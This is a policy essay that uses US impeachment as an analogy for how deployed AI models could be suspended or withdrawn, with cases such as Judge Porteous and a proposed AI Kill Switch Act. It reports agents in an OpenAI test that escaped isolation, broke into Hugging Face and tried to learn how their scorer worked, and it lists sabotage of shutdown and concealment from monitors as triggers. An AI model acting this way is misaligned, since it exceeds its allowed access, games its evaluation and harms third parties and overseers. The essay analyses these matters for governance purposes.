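# Impeachment as a model for suspending or withdrawing deployed AI systems

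## How impeachment works and what it means to stop an AI model

Impeachment is how the United States Congress removes presidents, federal judges and other federal officials for misconduct. The House of Representatives makes a formal accusation, the Senate holds a trial, and the official loses office if two-thirds of the senators present vote to convict. Strictly, "impeached" means only that the House has accused the official, though people often use it to mean "removed". The House has impeached three presidents, and none of them lost office as a result.

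Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have no such procedure. Companies and governments do stop them. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic took two of its models offline for every user after a US government order. But *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping a system. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

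The rules of impeachment cover many comparable questions for human officials, and there are more than two centuries of cases to judge them by. Breaking impeachment into its parts gives a list of decisions that anyone writing a rule for stopping a frontier model would also have to make, though the best answers may differ.

### One case from accusation to removal

G. Thomas Porteous Jr., a federal trial judge in New Orleans, was the most recent official to lose office through impeachment, and his case went through every stage.

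According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impeachment Process in the House of Representatives* (2024), an impeachment can begin when any member of the House submits a resolution proposing one, a committee opens an investigation under its general powers, or someone outside the House sends in evidence. The evidence against Porteous came from other judges. The federal judiciary investigates complaints about its own members under a 1980 statute, and in 2008 its policymaking body, the Judicial Conference, told the House that impeachment might be warranted. The House Judiciary Committee opened an inquiry soon afterwards. In such an inquiry, the committee can subpoena documents, question witnesses and hold hearings. If it finds enough evidence, it drafts articles of impeachment, which are written accusations much like a criminal indictment, and the full House can approve them by a simple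 majority.

The House impeached Porteous on March 11, 2010, on four articles, which the Congressional Record's *Impeachment of Judge G. Thomas Porteous, Jr* (2010) reprints. The first concerned his refusal to step aside from a lawsuit despite his corrupt financial relationship with one side's lawyers. As a state judge, he had steered appointments to their firm that earned it about $40,000, and the lawyers had passed about $20,000 to him. In the second, the House charged him with taking meals, trips, and house and car repairs from a bail bondsman while making rulings in the bondsman's favor. The third concerned false statements in his personal bankruptcy, which he had filed under a false name. The fourth concerned his lies to the Senate and the FBI in 1994 to win confirmation as a federal judge.

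The House then appointed five of its members as managers, who act as prosecutors in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impeachment Process in the Senate* (2024) describes the fixed rules for the first steps of the trial. Senators swear to do impartial justice, and the Senate summons the accused and requests a written answer to the charges. After that the rules are sparse, and the Senate largely designs each trial as it goes. In recent trials of judges, a committee of twelve senators, six recommended by each party's leader, has heard the witnesses and reported their testimony without recommending a verdict. The full Senate called no further witnesses in any of the four trials completed this way.

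The full Senate heard closing arguments in the Porteous case on December 7, 2010, and deliberated in private that evening. Before the verdict, Porteous asked for separate votes on the individual allegations in each article, and the Senate refused, 94 to 0. The request mattered because each article contained several allegations, so two-thirds of the senators could convict him on an article without two-thirds agreeing that he had committed any single act.

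Ninety-six senators voted on each article the next morning, so conviction required 64 votes. Article I passed 96 to 0, Article II 69 to 27 and Article III 88 to 8. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 111th Congress* (2010) gives 90 to 6 for Article IV. Conviction on any one article would have been enough. Senator Mark Kirk had voted for the charges as a member of the House, and Roll Call's *Senate Convicts New Orleans District Judge* (2010) records that he recused himself over the conflict of interest.

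A guilty verdict removes an official from office at once. The Senate then held a separate, optional vote on disqualification, which requires only a simple majority, and barred Porteous from future federal office by 94 to 2. Under the Constitution, the judgment "shall not extend further than to removal from Office" and disqualification, although prosecutors can still bring ordinary criminal charges. Porteous also could not expect a court to undo the verdict. The Supreme Court ruled in 1993 that courts may not review the Senate's trial procedures, and Cole and Garvey (2023), in *Impeachment and the Constitution*, describe the whole impeachment power as largely immune from judicial review.

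Almost nine months passed between the House vote and the verdict, and the inquiry had begun well before the vote. The House can move much faster. It has nearly always investigated before impeaching anyone, but in January 2021 it impeached President Donald Trump without an investigation, two days after a member introduced the resolution.

### The record to December 2026

The U.S. House of Representatives has impeached 21 people in 22 proceedings, including Trump twice. The table sorts the outcomes by the office each person held, using the House's *List of Individuals Impeached by the House of Representatives*.

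| Office | Impeachments | Convicted | Acquitted | Resigned before a verdict | Charges dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 15 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Presidents | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cabinet secretaries | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Senators | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 2 |

The Senate has convicted in 8 of the 17 impeachment trials it has finished, and every person convicted was a judge. It also disqualified three of the eight from future office. President Richard Nixon is not counted because he resigned in 1974 before the House could vote on impeachment.

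The House impeached no one in 2025, or in 2026 up to early December. The last official it impeached was Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, in February 2024. The Senate dismissed the charges that April. USAFacts' *How many Americans have been impeached?* lists a total of 22 as of November 10, 2026.

Any member can bring an impeachment resolution directly to the House floor. The House must then take it up within two legislative days, but it need not vote on the charges themselves. It can table the resolution, which kills it, or refer it to the Judiciary Committee, where ordinary impeachment resolutions start. The House did one of each in the fall of 2026. In September it voted 232 to 147 to table a resolution by Representative Al Green against President Trump, according to *Rep. Himes helps table Trump impeachment vote* (Larkin, 2026). On November 10 it voted 211 to 204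 to send Representative Thomas Massie's articles against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to committee, which *House Republicans sidestep effort to impeach Hegseth* (Kime, 2026) describes as quashing the effort. The effort probably will go no further, though the committee could still take up the articles. Green introduced another resolution against Trump on December 3, and it went to the same committee that day, according to LegiList's *HRES 1684* (2026). None of these steps was an impeachment, because the House never approved the charges.

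### What stopping a model involves

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights", together with the software that runs them on specialized chips. The ways to stop a model differ in how much they interrupt and how easily the provider can reverse them.

The mildest way to stop a model, technically, is to cut off access. The provider refuses requests from some or all users but keeps the weights unchanged on its servers, so it can restore access later. Losing access can still be drastic for customers whose products depend on the model.

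Cutting off users may not stop work already under way. Many models now run as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, so someone may also have to halt the computation itself. Perez recounts a case from July 2026 that shows how difficult this can be. During an internal OpenAI test, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A victim can block intruders from its own network, but that alone does not stop processes running on someone else's machines.

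A provider can also restrict a capability and leave the rest of the model running. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two models in the June 2026 order, were the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, programs that screen requests, which sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It lifted some of those safeguards for Mythos 5, which it released only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Impeachment has no close counterpart, because the Senate cannot convict a judge and leave him on the bench for civil cases only.

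Finally, a provider can permanently retire a version while continuing to offer others. It may store the retired version's weights or delete them. If a model exists only on the provider's machines, deleting every copy is the only step that nobody can undo.

A suspension is a temporary halt to a model's availability, with a possible return to service, while a withdrawal is a lasting end to it. People do not always use the words this way. Perez writes that Anthropic "withdrew" its two models in June 2026, but they were back worldwide by July 1, so this was a suspension.

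All of this assumes that somebody controls the machines a model runs on. For a hosted model, the provider does, because it owns or rents the servers. Users send requests over the internet and never receive the weights. If the provider stops answering those requests, nobody can use the model unless they have stolen a copy.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. It can later take down the download page, stop issuing updates and ask large cloud companies to stop offering the model, and a government can order some of these steps. These steps don't affect copies already on private computers, and no one has a complete list of those copies. Restrictions on use are also weaker, because classifiers on the developer's servers do not screen requests on a user's own machine, and a user with the weights can retrain the model to weaken its safeguards. A decision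 can therefore fully bind an open-weight model only before its release. The comparison with removal from office fits hosted models much better, because a decision about them can still take full effect after release.

### The parts to compare

A working off-switch does not determine who has the authority to use it. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he retained. This figure probably overstates how rare stops are, because the collection excludes systems that someone stopped before they caused harm. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and agents. Impeachment can be a useful model only for the legal and institutional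 part, because a voting rule cannot help when nobody is technically able to halt an agent.

That part divides into seven elements.

| Element | In impeachment | The question for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Treason, bribery or "other high Crimes and Misdemeanors", which need not be ordinary crimes | What event or finding permits a stop? |
| Accuser and judge | The House accuses and the Senate tries | May one body both bring the case and decide it? |
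| Proof | Each senator chooses how sure to be | How probable must the danger be? |
| Votes | A simple majority to accuse, two-thirds of senators present to convict | How many of the deciders must agree? |
| Interim measures | The accusation alone leaves the official in office | May anyone suspend the model while the case is open? |
| Consequences | Removal, with an optional bar on future office | Restriction, suspension or withdrawal, and on what terms can the model return? |
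| Rights of the accused | A summons, a written answer, counsel and a trial | Who receives notice and a hearing? |

This report uses impeachment as an analogy. No law treats an AI system as an officer, and Congress cannot impeach one. Article II of the Constitution covers the president, the vice president and "all civil Officers of the United States", and the Senate has read those words narrowly. In 1799 it dismissed the charges in its first impeachment case, against Senator William Blount, concluding that a senator was not a civil officer. Anyone who stops a model today needs another source of authority, which is hard to find in the United States. Perez finds that Congress has enacted no federal regime for stopping AI systems, and that the June 2026 executive order on frontier AI leaves open who may order a halt.

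## What conduct justifies removal

Most disputes over the grounds for impeachment concern the phrase "other high Crimes and Misdemeanors", because the Constitution defines treason in a separate article and bribery is a familiar crime. No court has settled what the phrase means, and Congress interprets it case by case.

For a frontier model, the equivalent of impeachable conduct is a trigger, the event or finding that permits a stop. A trigger that is too narrow leaves a dangerous model running, while one that is too loose lets officials stop safe models for bad reasons. Delegates to the Constitutional Convention faced much the same choice about presidents.

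### How the phrase reached the Constitution

The phrase "high crimes and misdemeanors" comes from England, where the House of Commons brought impeachment charges and the House of Lords tried them. Cole and Garvey describe charges of misapplying funds, neglecting duties, corruption and betraying the public trust. Parliament could impeach anyone except the monarch, convict by a simple majority, and punish with fines, prison or death. The American colonies and early states kept the procedure but mostly used it against officeholders, and only to remove them.

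The Constitutional Convention of 1787 considered several grounds for removing a president. In June, the delegates chose "malpractice or neglect of duty". James Madison argued that the country needed protection against a president's "incapacity, negligence, or perfidy". By August a drafting committee had changed the grounds to treason, bribery or corruption, and in early September another committee cut them to treason and bribery.

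George Mason objected that treason would not cover every attempt to subvert the Constitution, or the conduct of Warren Hastings, the governor general of India, whom Parliament was then pursuing for corruption and abuse of power. He proposed adding "maladministration", a ground already in many state constitutions. Madison replied that such a vague term would give the president "a tenure during pleasure of the Senate". Mason then offered "other high crimes and misdemeanors", and the delegates accepted it.

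This history rules out removal for bad management alone or for unpopular policies, but it does not show that the delegates wanted to require a crime. They had just rejected a list of two crimes as too short. Madison thought "maladministration" was too broad, but he had wanted some protection against incapacity and negligence.

### Three readings

On the narrowest reading, Congress may remove an official only for a crime that a prosecutor could charge. Benjamin Curtis, a former Supreme Court justice, argued for a version of this when he defended President Andrew Johnson in 1868. Treason and bribery are both crimes, and the phrase "other high Crimes and Misdemeanors" suggests more of the same kind. The Constitution also uses the word "conviction", and it lists impeachment as an exception to the rule that juries try all crimes. One can also argue that, in fairness, officials should be able to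 know in advance what conduct could lead to removal.

The English evidence for this reading is disputed. Cole and Garvey cite the historian Clayton Roberts, who argued that Parliament under the Stuart kings impeached people only for breaking existing law, and the scholar Raoul Berger, who argued the opposite. The American evidence is mostly against it. Congress had not yet passed any federal criminal statutes when the Convention chose the phrase. At Virginia's ratifying convention, Madison said it would be an impeachable misdemeanor for a president to gather a minority of the states to approve a treaty at the expense of the rest. A criminal code would be unlikely to include that conduct.

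Most of the founders' surviving explanations fit a second reading, that the ground for removal is serious abuse of office. Alexander Hamilton described impeachable offenses as violations of "some public trust". James Iredell, later a Supreme Court justice, told North Carolina's convention that a president could be impeached for taking a bribe or acting from a corrupt motive, but not for "want of judgment". Edmund Randolph of Virginia likewise distinguished a "willful mistake of the heart" from an incorrect opinion. On this reading, the official must have seriously harmed the public and acted in bad faith. Judge Porteous, who took gifts from the bail bondsman, fits this description well.

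*The Comparative Constitutional Law of Presidential Impeachment* (2021), by the legal scholars Tom Ginsburg, Aziz Huq and David Landau, takes a broader, political view. It compares impeachment across many countries and argues that Americans concentrate too much on the individual wrongdoer. Because a president serves a fixed term, a country whose government has stopped functioning may have no lawful way other than impeachment to replace it before the next election. Other countries have often used impeachment for this purpose. Paraguay's constitution, for example, permits removal for poor performance of duties, and its Congress used that ground against President Fernando Lugo in 2012.

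Their argument is more about what impeachment is useful for than what the drafters meant in 1787. As a reading of the American text, it has to overcome Madison's objection, because a president whom the legislature can remove whenever it declares a crisis comes close to serving at its pleasure. The abuse-of-office reading has the best support of the three, though Cole and Garvey call the founding-era evidence relatively sparse.

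A closed list of prohibited events gives AI companies fair notice but leaves out failures that nobody foresaw. Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice who wrote the leading early commentary on the Constitution, thought political offenses were too varied for any statute to list. His objection seems at least as strong for a technology whose abilities change every few months.

### Removal without fault

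John Pickering, a federal trial judge in New Hampshire, was the first official the Senate convicted. Customs officers had seized a ship, and Pickering returned it to its owner without the required proof that the owner had paid or secured the duties. He refused to hear the government's witnesses and then to allow an appeal. He also appeared on the bench drunk and swearing. The House impeached him in 1803 for all of this.

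Pickering did not attend his trial. His son petitioned the Senate, explaining that the judge had been insane for more than two years and was not responsible for what he did. The senators heard evidence of the illness and convicted him anyway in March 1804, by 19 votes to 7 on each article.

Pickering's removal is a weak legal precedent. The vote followed party lines, and the senators decided only whether he was "guilty as charged", after refusing to vote on whether his acts were high crimes and misdemeanors. He was also a judge, and the Constitution gives judges their seats "during good Behaviour", which some lawyers read as a stricter condition than the one on presidents. Still, the case shows that in practice the Senate will remove someone who cannot do the job, even when he probably could not form a guilty intention.

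The Constitution contained no procedure for retiring a sick judge against his will, so Congress had to accuse an ill man of misconduct to remove him. Since 1967, the Twenty-fifth Amendment has provided a separate procedure for presidential inability that requires no accusation. AI law needs a similar procedure. If a statute lets officials stop a model only for something that resembles misconduct, they will have to leave a merely defective model running or describe its defect as wrongdoing.

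### Lower bars for removal

Congress has often set a lower bar for removing officials on independent commissions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the usual statute allows the president to dismiss them for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Inefficiency is far less serious than a high crime, and an honest official who does the work badly can be dismissed for it.

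That formula lost most of its force on June 29, 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). President Trump had dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 without alleging any of the three grounds. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that the Constitution entitled him to do so because the commission exercises executive power. The president can now remove the heads of most independent agencies at will. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) notes that the dissenting justices counted among the affected agencies the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, either of which a lawmaker might well have copied when designing an AI regulator.

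The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently on the same day. Its governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". Trump had tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook for allegedly committing mortgage fraud before she joined the board, which she denies. His administration argued that "cause" included any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. Cook argued that it meant only the few grounds in other removal statutes, such as neglect of duty.

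In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both definitions by 5 to 4 and required a "substantial threshold". The majority said courts should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The main issue is whether the stated cause really implies "an unfitness for the place" or the president simply wants a more agreeable replacement. The majority decided the case on the narrower ground that Cook had received no proper notice or chance to respond, so its remarks on cause are guidance and not a full definition.

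Nobody has yet decided whether the allegation against Cook is sufficient for removal. The White House set up a three-member committee to consider it and scheduled a hearing for December 2026. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that she declined to attend and that her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made.

The Court's concern with pretext is useful for AI. A government might give the same official reason for stopping a model whether it is acting because the model is dangerous or because it dislikes the company that made it. A rule could require the government to show how its finding relates to the danger of keeping that model in service. Under such a rule, an accounting violation at the company, however serious, would not justify switching off its model.

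A vote of no confidence has the lowest bar for removal because it requires no grounds. The legislature in a parliamentary system can use one to bring down the government without proving misconduct or incapacity. The British House of Commons brought down James Callaghan's government this way in 1979, by 311 votes to 310. Madison feared something close to this for the presidency, but parliamentary systems are designed around it, and an election or a new government normally follows.

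AI companies already have this kind of freedom over their own models. A provider can retire a version because it costs too much to run or few people use it. A demanding trigger is needed mainly when someone else wants to stop a model against the provider's wishes.

### Past incidents and future risks

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security this power. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill had not yet passed in late November, when its lead sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

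The secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
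- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining access to its own weights without permission.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.

The four differ greatly in how much harm they require. A model whose unintended conduct killed nine people would not meet the damage clause unless it also did enormous economic damage. The loss-of-control clause requires no harm. Read literally, it could cover a coding assistant that alters a failing test instead of fixing the program, since nobody intended it to pass the test that way. Madison saw the same problem with "maladministration", a ground so broad that almost any official would meet it. Instead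 of narrowing the clause, the bill requires any order to be proportionate to the incident. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says the response can range from slowing a system down to shutting it off.

The sabotage clause has a different limit, because it applies only after someone has given a lawful shutdown instruction. It would work best as a ground for the government to step in when a company has tried and failed to stop a model. The clause also does not specify who must interfere, so it seems to cover an employee who blocks a shutdown as well as a model that does.

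The EU AI Act is more forward-looking, allowing regulators to act before a disaster has happened. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can demand safety measures when an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", and can also restrict or withdraw a model. For systems in the Act's high-risk category, such as some used in hiring or medicine, a national authority can require corrective action if a system presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, even if it complies with the Act.

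Suppose evaluators conclude that a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $20 billion in damage over the next year. The expected loss is $200 million, twice the damage threshold in the American bill. A regulator concerned with risk could reasonably act on that estimate. Under the bill's damage clause, the secretary would have to wait for the damage to occur, although one of the other three clauses might apply sooner. The bill does require the secretary to consider making companies build graduated controls for use when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of a covered incident, but the secretary can use the emergency power to order a stop only after an incident has occurred.

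The EU Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar, but Perez points out that such requirements rarely specify who may stop a system and when.

Impeachment is further from product safety than either of these AI rules. Congress removes officials to protect the public and leaves punishment to the courts, but it needs a past act to justify removal and usually looks for bad intent. Intent matters partly because it makes removal seem deserved. It also helps Congress predict future conduct, because a judge who has sold one ruling may well sell another, while a judge who misread a statute can be corrected. A safety regulator can order the recall of a car with defective brakes without showing that the manufacturer meant harm, or even that the brakes have failed on the road.

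For AI models, the better reason to consider intent seems to be that it helps predict what a model will do. Nobody has to decide whether a model deserves blame before switching it off. Evidence that a model concealed its abilities still matters because it suggests earlier safety tests understated the danger. A single incident can also be more informative than it would be for a human official, because copies of a model share the same weights. A flaw in one copy probably exists in the others, though different instructions and safeguards may keep it from showing.

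The American bill falls between impeachment and product safety law. Like impeachment, it requires a past event, but nobody has to prove the company was at fault. Concealment and sabotage sound like charges against a dishonest official, and the secretary would have to decide what counts as an AI system's "intention". The damage clause avoids most of that problem, because investigators can count deaths and losses without knowing why the system acted.

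A purely risk-based trigger has the opposite weakness, because every capable model presents some risk and a regulator with a weak case could still find something to cite. The words "serious and substantiated" in the EU Act help, but they leave a great deal to the regulator's judgment. The better design probably combines a short list of incidents that justify immediate action with a separate ground for acting on evidence of serious future danger.

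### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face is a good test of these standards because it involved alarming behavior but apparently limited damage. OpenAI was measuring the agents' cybersecurity skills and had relaxed some of its normal restrictions. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal server to leave the test environment. They then gained access to some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models, its public datasets or the software it distributes.

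The first accounts described a system trying to steal the answers to its test. According to Perez, a later investigation by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automated scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers.

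A person who did this would probably face criminal charges, because federal law prohibits intentionally entering a computer without authorization. But an AI system cannot be a defendant, and the public accounts do not suggest that OpenAI's staff meant the agents to enter Hugging Face, so under the crime-only reading nobody has committed the offense.

The answer is less certain under the abuse-of-office reading. The agents had no public office, but they used the access OpenAI gave them for a purpose it had not approved, and they tried to evade the scorer. That resembles a breach of trust more than an honest mistake, but investigators cannot reliably infer enough about the agents' motives from logs and messages to call it willful. OpenAI seems to have shown poor judgment about how well it had isolated a dangerous test, but Iredell would not have impeached a president for such an error.

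The lower bars are easier to meet. "Neglect of duty" could plausibly describe a company that let its agents escape and learned about it only after they had attacked someone else. *Trump v. Cook* is harder to apply because it requires a connection between the misconduct and the job. The agents misbehaved in an internal test with reduced safeguards, whereas the public uses models with production safeguards in place. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the production safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. If that is right, the incident is stronger evidence against OpenAI's testing practices than against the models it sells. But safeguards can detect an attack without preventing it, and a regulator would want someone other than OpenAI to check the claim. A no-confidence vote would avoid these questions, since a majority could stop the model simply because it no longer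 trusted the company.

On a risk-based view, what the agents proved able to do matters more than the limited damage they caused. They found an unknown vulnerability, coordinated in large numbers and attacked an outside company without being told to. That seems enough for a serious concern about any product built on the same models, but perhaps not enough to justify withdrawing one with much stronger safeguards. There is also a question of whether the EU Act applies. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had not planned a real-world test, but the exercise became something close to one when its agents reached Hugging Face's servers.

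The American bill's exclusion for testing poses a similar problem. Apart from that exclusion, the incident fits the loss-of-control clause fairly clearly, because the agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended. The concealment clause might also apply, if an automated scorer counts as a monitoring mechanism. The other two clauses seem to fit poorly. The agents evaded a scorer, which is different from defying a shutdown instruction, and the reported damage involved no deaths and nothing that suggests losses near $100 million.

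OpenAI could argue that the incident took place during a test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described it that way at the time, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". OpenAI lost control of the environment when the agents reached the internet, and Hugging Face had never agreed to take part.

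The bill does not define the phrase "or other structured testing", which creates a difficulty for the government. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment and meets two further conditions. "Other" structured testing would therefore seem to include tests that fail one of those conditions, such as a test in an environment that was not properly controlled. On that reading, a company could lose control of an experiment and still keep the exemption.

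The government's reading fits the bill's purpose better. It is hard to see why Congress would exempt an attack on an uninvolved company, and the sponsors cited this incident when they announced the bill on July 23. But they had not drafted the text with the incident in mind. The posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its own models as the source.

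The bill also might not cover the model at all if the agents ran on one that OpenAI kept for internal use, however dangerously it behaved in testing, because the bill applies to companies that make the technology available to third parties.

Congress could fix both problems with small changes. It could end the testing exemption as soon as a system acts on a computer whose owner has not agreed to the test, and extend the bill to models that a covered company uses only internally. The exemption would still cover ordinary red-teaming, which matters because companies will look less hard for dangerous behavior if finding it in a properly contained test can get their models shut down.

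## Who brings the case and who decides

A trigger takes effect only when someone with authority decides that the facts meet it. Impeachment divides that authority between the House, which brings the charges, and the Senate, which decides the case. Most rules for stopping AI models, including several now before Congress, give both jobs to one office.

### Why the Constitution uses two chambers

For most of the summer of 1787, the Constitutional Convention expected judges to try impeachments. A committee moved the trials to the Senate in early September, and Madison objected. He thought the president would depend too much on Congress if one chamber could accuse him and the other could remove him, and he preferred the Supreme Court or a tribunal that included it. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania replied that the Court would have too few members and might be corrupted. Roger Sherman of Connecticut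 added that the president would have appointed the judges, and the delegates kept the trials in the Senate.

Hamilton defended the choice the following March in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the Constitution. In No. 65 he predicted that impeachments would split the public into hostile camps, and that party strength might decide cases that ought to depend on guilt. The deciding body therefore had to be secure enough to acquit someone whom elected representatives had accused. Hamilton doubted that a small court would have the nerve or the public credibility to do that. He also argued that the same judges should not decide both an impeachment and any later criminal charges against the removed official.

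In Federalist No. 66, Hamilton gave two reasons for dividing impeachment between two chambers. The division keeps the same people from being both accusers and judges, and it protects the accused from a hostile faction that controls one chamber. These dangers need different remedies. Investigators who have spent months building a case tend to believe it, and an agency can correct for that by having colleagues who did not work on the case decide it. That does little against a faction, because those colleagues answer to the same boss as the investigators, and protection against a faction requires a decider it does not control.

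Congress itself offers less of that protection than Hamilton expected. When one party holds both chambers and its members vote together, the protection must come mostly from the two-thirds rule.

### How the House argues and the Senate listens

The House managers prosecute the case and begin by reading the charges aloud in the Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House usually authorizes them to hire lawyers, issue subpoenas and file written arguments. The managers answer the official's defense in a filing called a replication. They can question witnesses but have no vote on the verdict.

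The House usually appoints five managers for the trial of a judge, though it has appointed as few as three and as many as nine. Smelcer (2010), in *The Role of the Senate in Judicial Impeachment Proceedings*, calculated that the majority party had supplied about 68 percent of the managers on average. Three of the five managers in the Porteous case were Democrats, who then controlled the House, and two were Republicans.

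Senators play a more passive part, submitting questions in writing for the presiding officer to read out. They may debate only in closed session. The separation between accusers and judges depends partly on senators' willingness to recuse themselves. The Senate has excused members from a trial only when they asked, so a senator who voted for the charges while serving in the House could still vote on the verdict.

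So few senators attended the 1933 trial of Judge Harold Louderback that in 1935 the Senate changed its rules to let a trial committee hear the witnesses. It first used the new rule in 1986, for Judge Harry Claiborne. According to Smelcer, the committee can rule on requests to admit testimony from earlier proceedings or to give witnesses immunity, or it can leave such questions to the full Senate. In 1989 one committee refused Judge Walter Nixon's request that the Senate pay his lawyers $75 an hour. After hearing the witnesses, the committee sends the other senators a transcript, which can run to thousands of pages, and sometimes a summary of the facts.

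This is a sensible way to handle complicated evidence, because a small group has time to hear it properly and a much larger group still decides the verdict. The weakness is that most of the people who vote have never seen the witnesses, and some probably have not read the transcript.

### Why courts do not review the verdict

Walter Nixon, a federal trial judge in Mississippi, challenged his removal in the Supreme Court. A jury had convicted him of lying to a grand jury, and he went to prison but refused to resign, so he kept his judicial salary. A Senate committee heard ten witnesses, including Nixon, over four days, and the full Senate then removed him. Nixon argued that the Constitution gives the Senate the power to "try" impeachments, and that senators who had not heard the evidence had not tried him.

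In *Nixon v. United States* (1993), all nine justices ruled against Walter Nixon, a federal judge whom the Senate had removed. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for six of them that courts could not review the Senate's trial. He reasoned that the Constitution gives the Senate the "sole" power to try impeachments, and that the word "try" was too imprecise for judges to enforce. He added that judicial review would let judges supervise the procedure meant to check them, since Congress can remove judges only by impeachment. He also warned that if a removed president could sue, the country might spend months unsure who was in charge.

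The other three justices agreed only with the result. Byron White, joined by Harry Blackmun, thought that courts could hear such a case but that the Senate had given Nixon a real trial. David Souter wanted courts to be able to intervene in an extreme case, such as a conviction decided by a coin toss.

Neither of Rehnquist's practical reasons against judicial review applies well to AI models. Models do not supervise the courts, so judges have no conflict of interest in reviewing an order to stop one. No successor takes office when a model goes offline, and a provider that has kept the weights can usually restore the model if a court finds the order unlawful. In Nixon's case, the Court could point out that two elected chambers had acted against him and that two-thirds of the senators had to agree. A company whose model is shut down by a single official has no similar protection, so there is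 less reason to trust the first decision and a stronger case for judicial review.

### Who can stop a deployed model now

Four kinds of decision-maker could stop a deployed frontier model in December 2026. They differ in who starts the case and who can overturn the result.

| Decision-maker | Source of authority | Who starts the case | Who can overturn the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its control of the servers | The developer | Usually nobody, though customers may sue |
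| The US executive | Laws written for other purposes | The agency that decides | Federal courts, within limits |
| A US court | General law, such as consumer protection | A plaintiff with standing | Higher courts |
| The European Commission | The EU AI Act | The Commission, sometimes after an alert | The EU's courts |

The developer can act fastest and usually knows the most. But it loses revenue when it stops a model, so it is biased toward leaving models running when it should suspend them. If the developer rents its servers, the cloud company might also be able to cut it off under their contract. Perez proposes giving a public authority emergency power to order a stop at this infrastructure level, which would help when the developer cannot or will not act.

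To suspend or withdraw an AI system, the US executive has to rely on laws written for other purposes. The main example is export controls, which the government used for its June 2026 order to Anthropic. They restrict who may receive a technology, and they can apply to foreign nationals inside the United States. Each of these laws also has its own rules on review. Congress exempted decisions under the main export-control statute, passed in 2018, from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging an agency in court. That may make sense for missile parts, but it leaves an AI company with few ways to contest a mistaken safety judgment.

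Consumer protection law can also provide the authority to suspend an AI system. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance in its stores for five years. The agency used its general power over unfair business practices, without any AI statute.

Sometimes the government asks a company to hold back a model without ordering it to. Perez reports that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026, under protest, after a government request based on voluntary agreements. A company that expects to need the government's goodwill may find such a request hard to refuse. It also has little to challenge in court, because there is no formal order.

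A lawsuit separates the roles most clearly, since the plaintiff accuses and a judge who took no part in the investigation decides. But the plaintiff needs a legal claim, and American law provides no general claim on the ground that a model is too dangerous to run. A state attorney general might allege deceptive marketing, or an injured person might allege a defective product. The judge would then decide that claim, which could be only loosely related to the safety problem.

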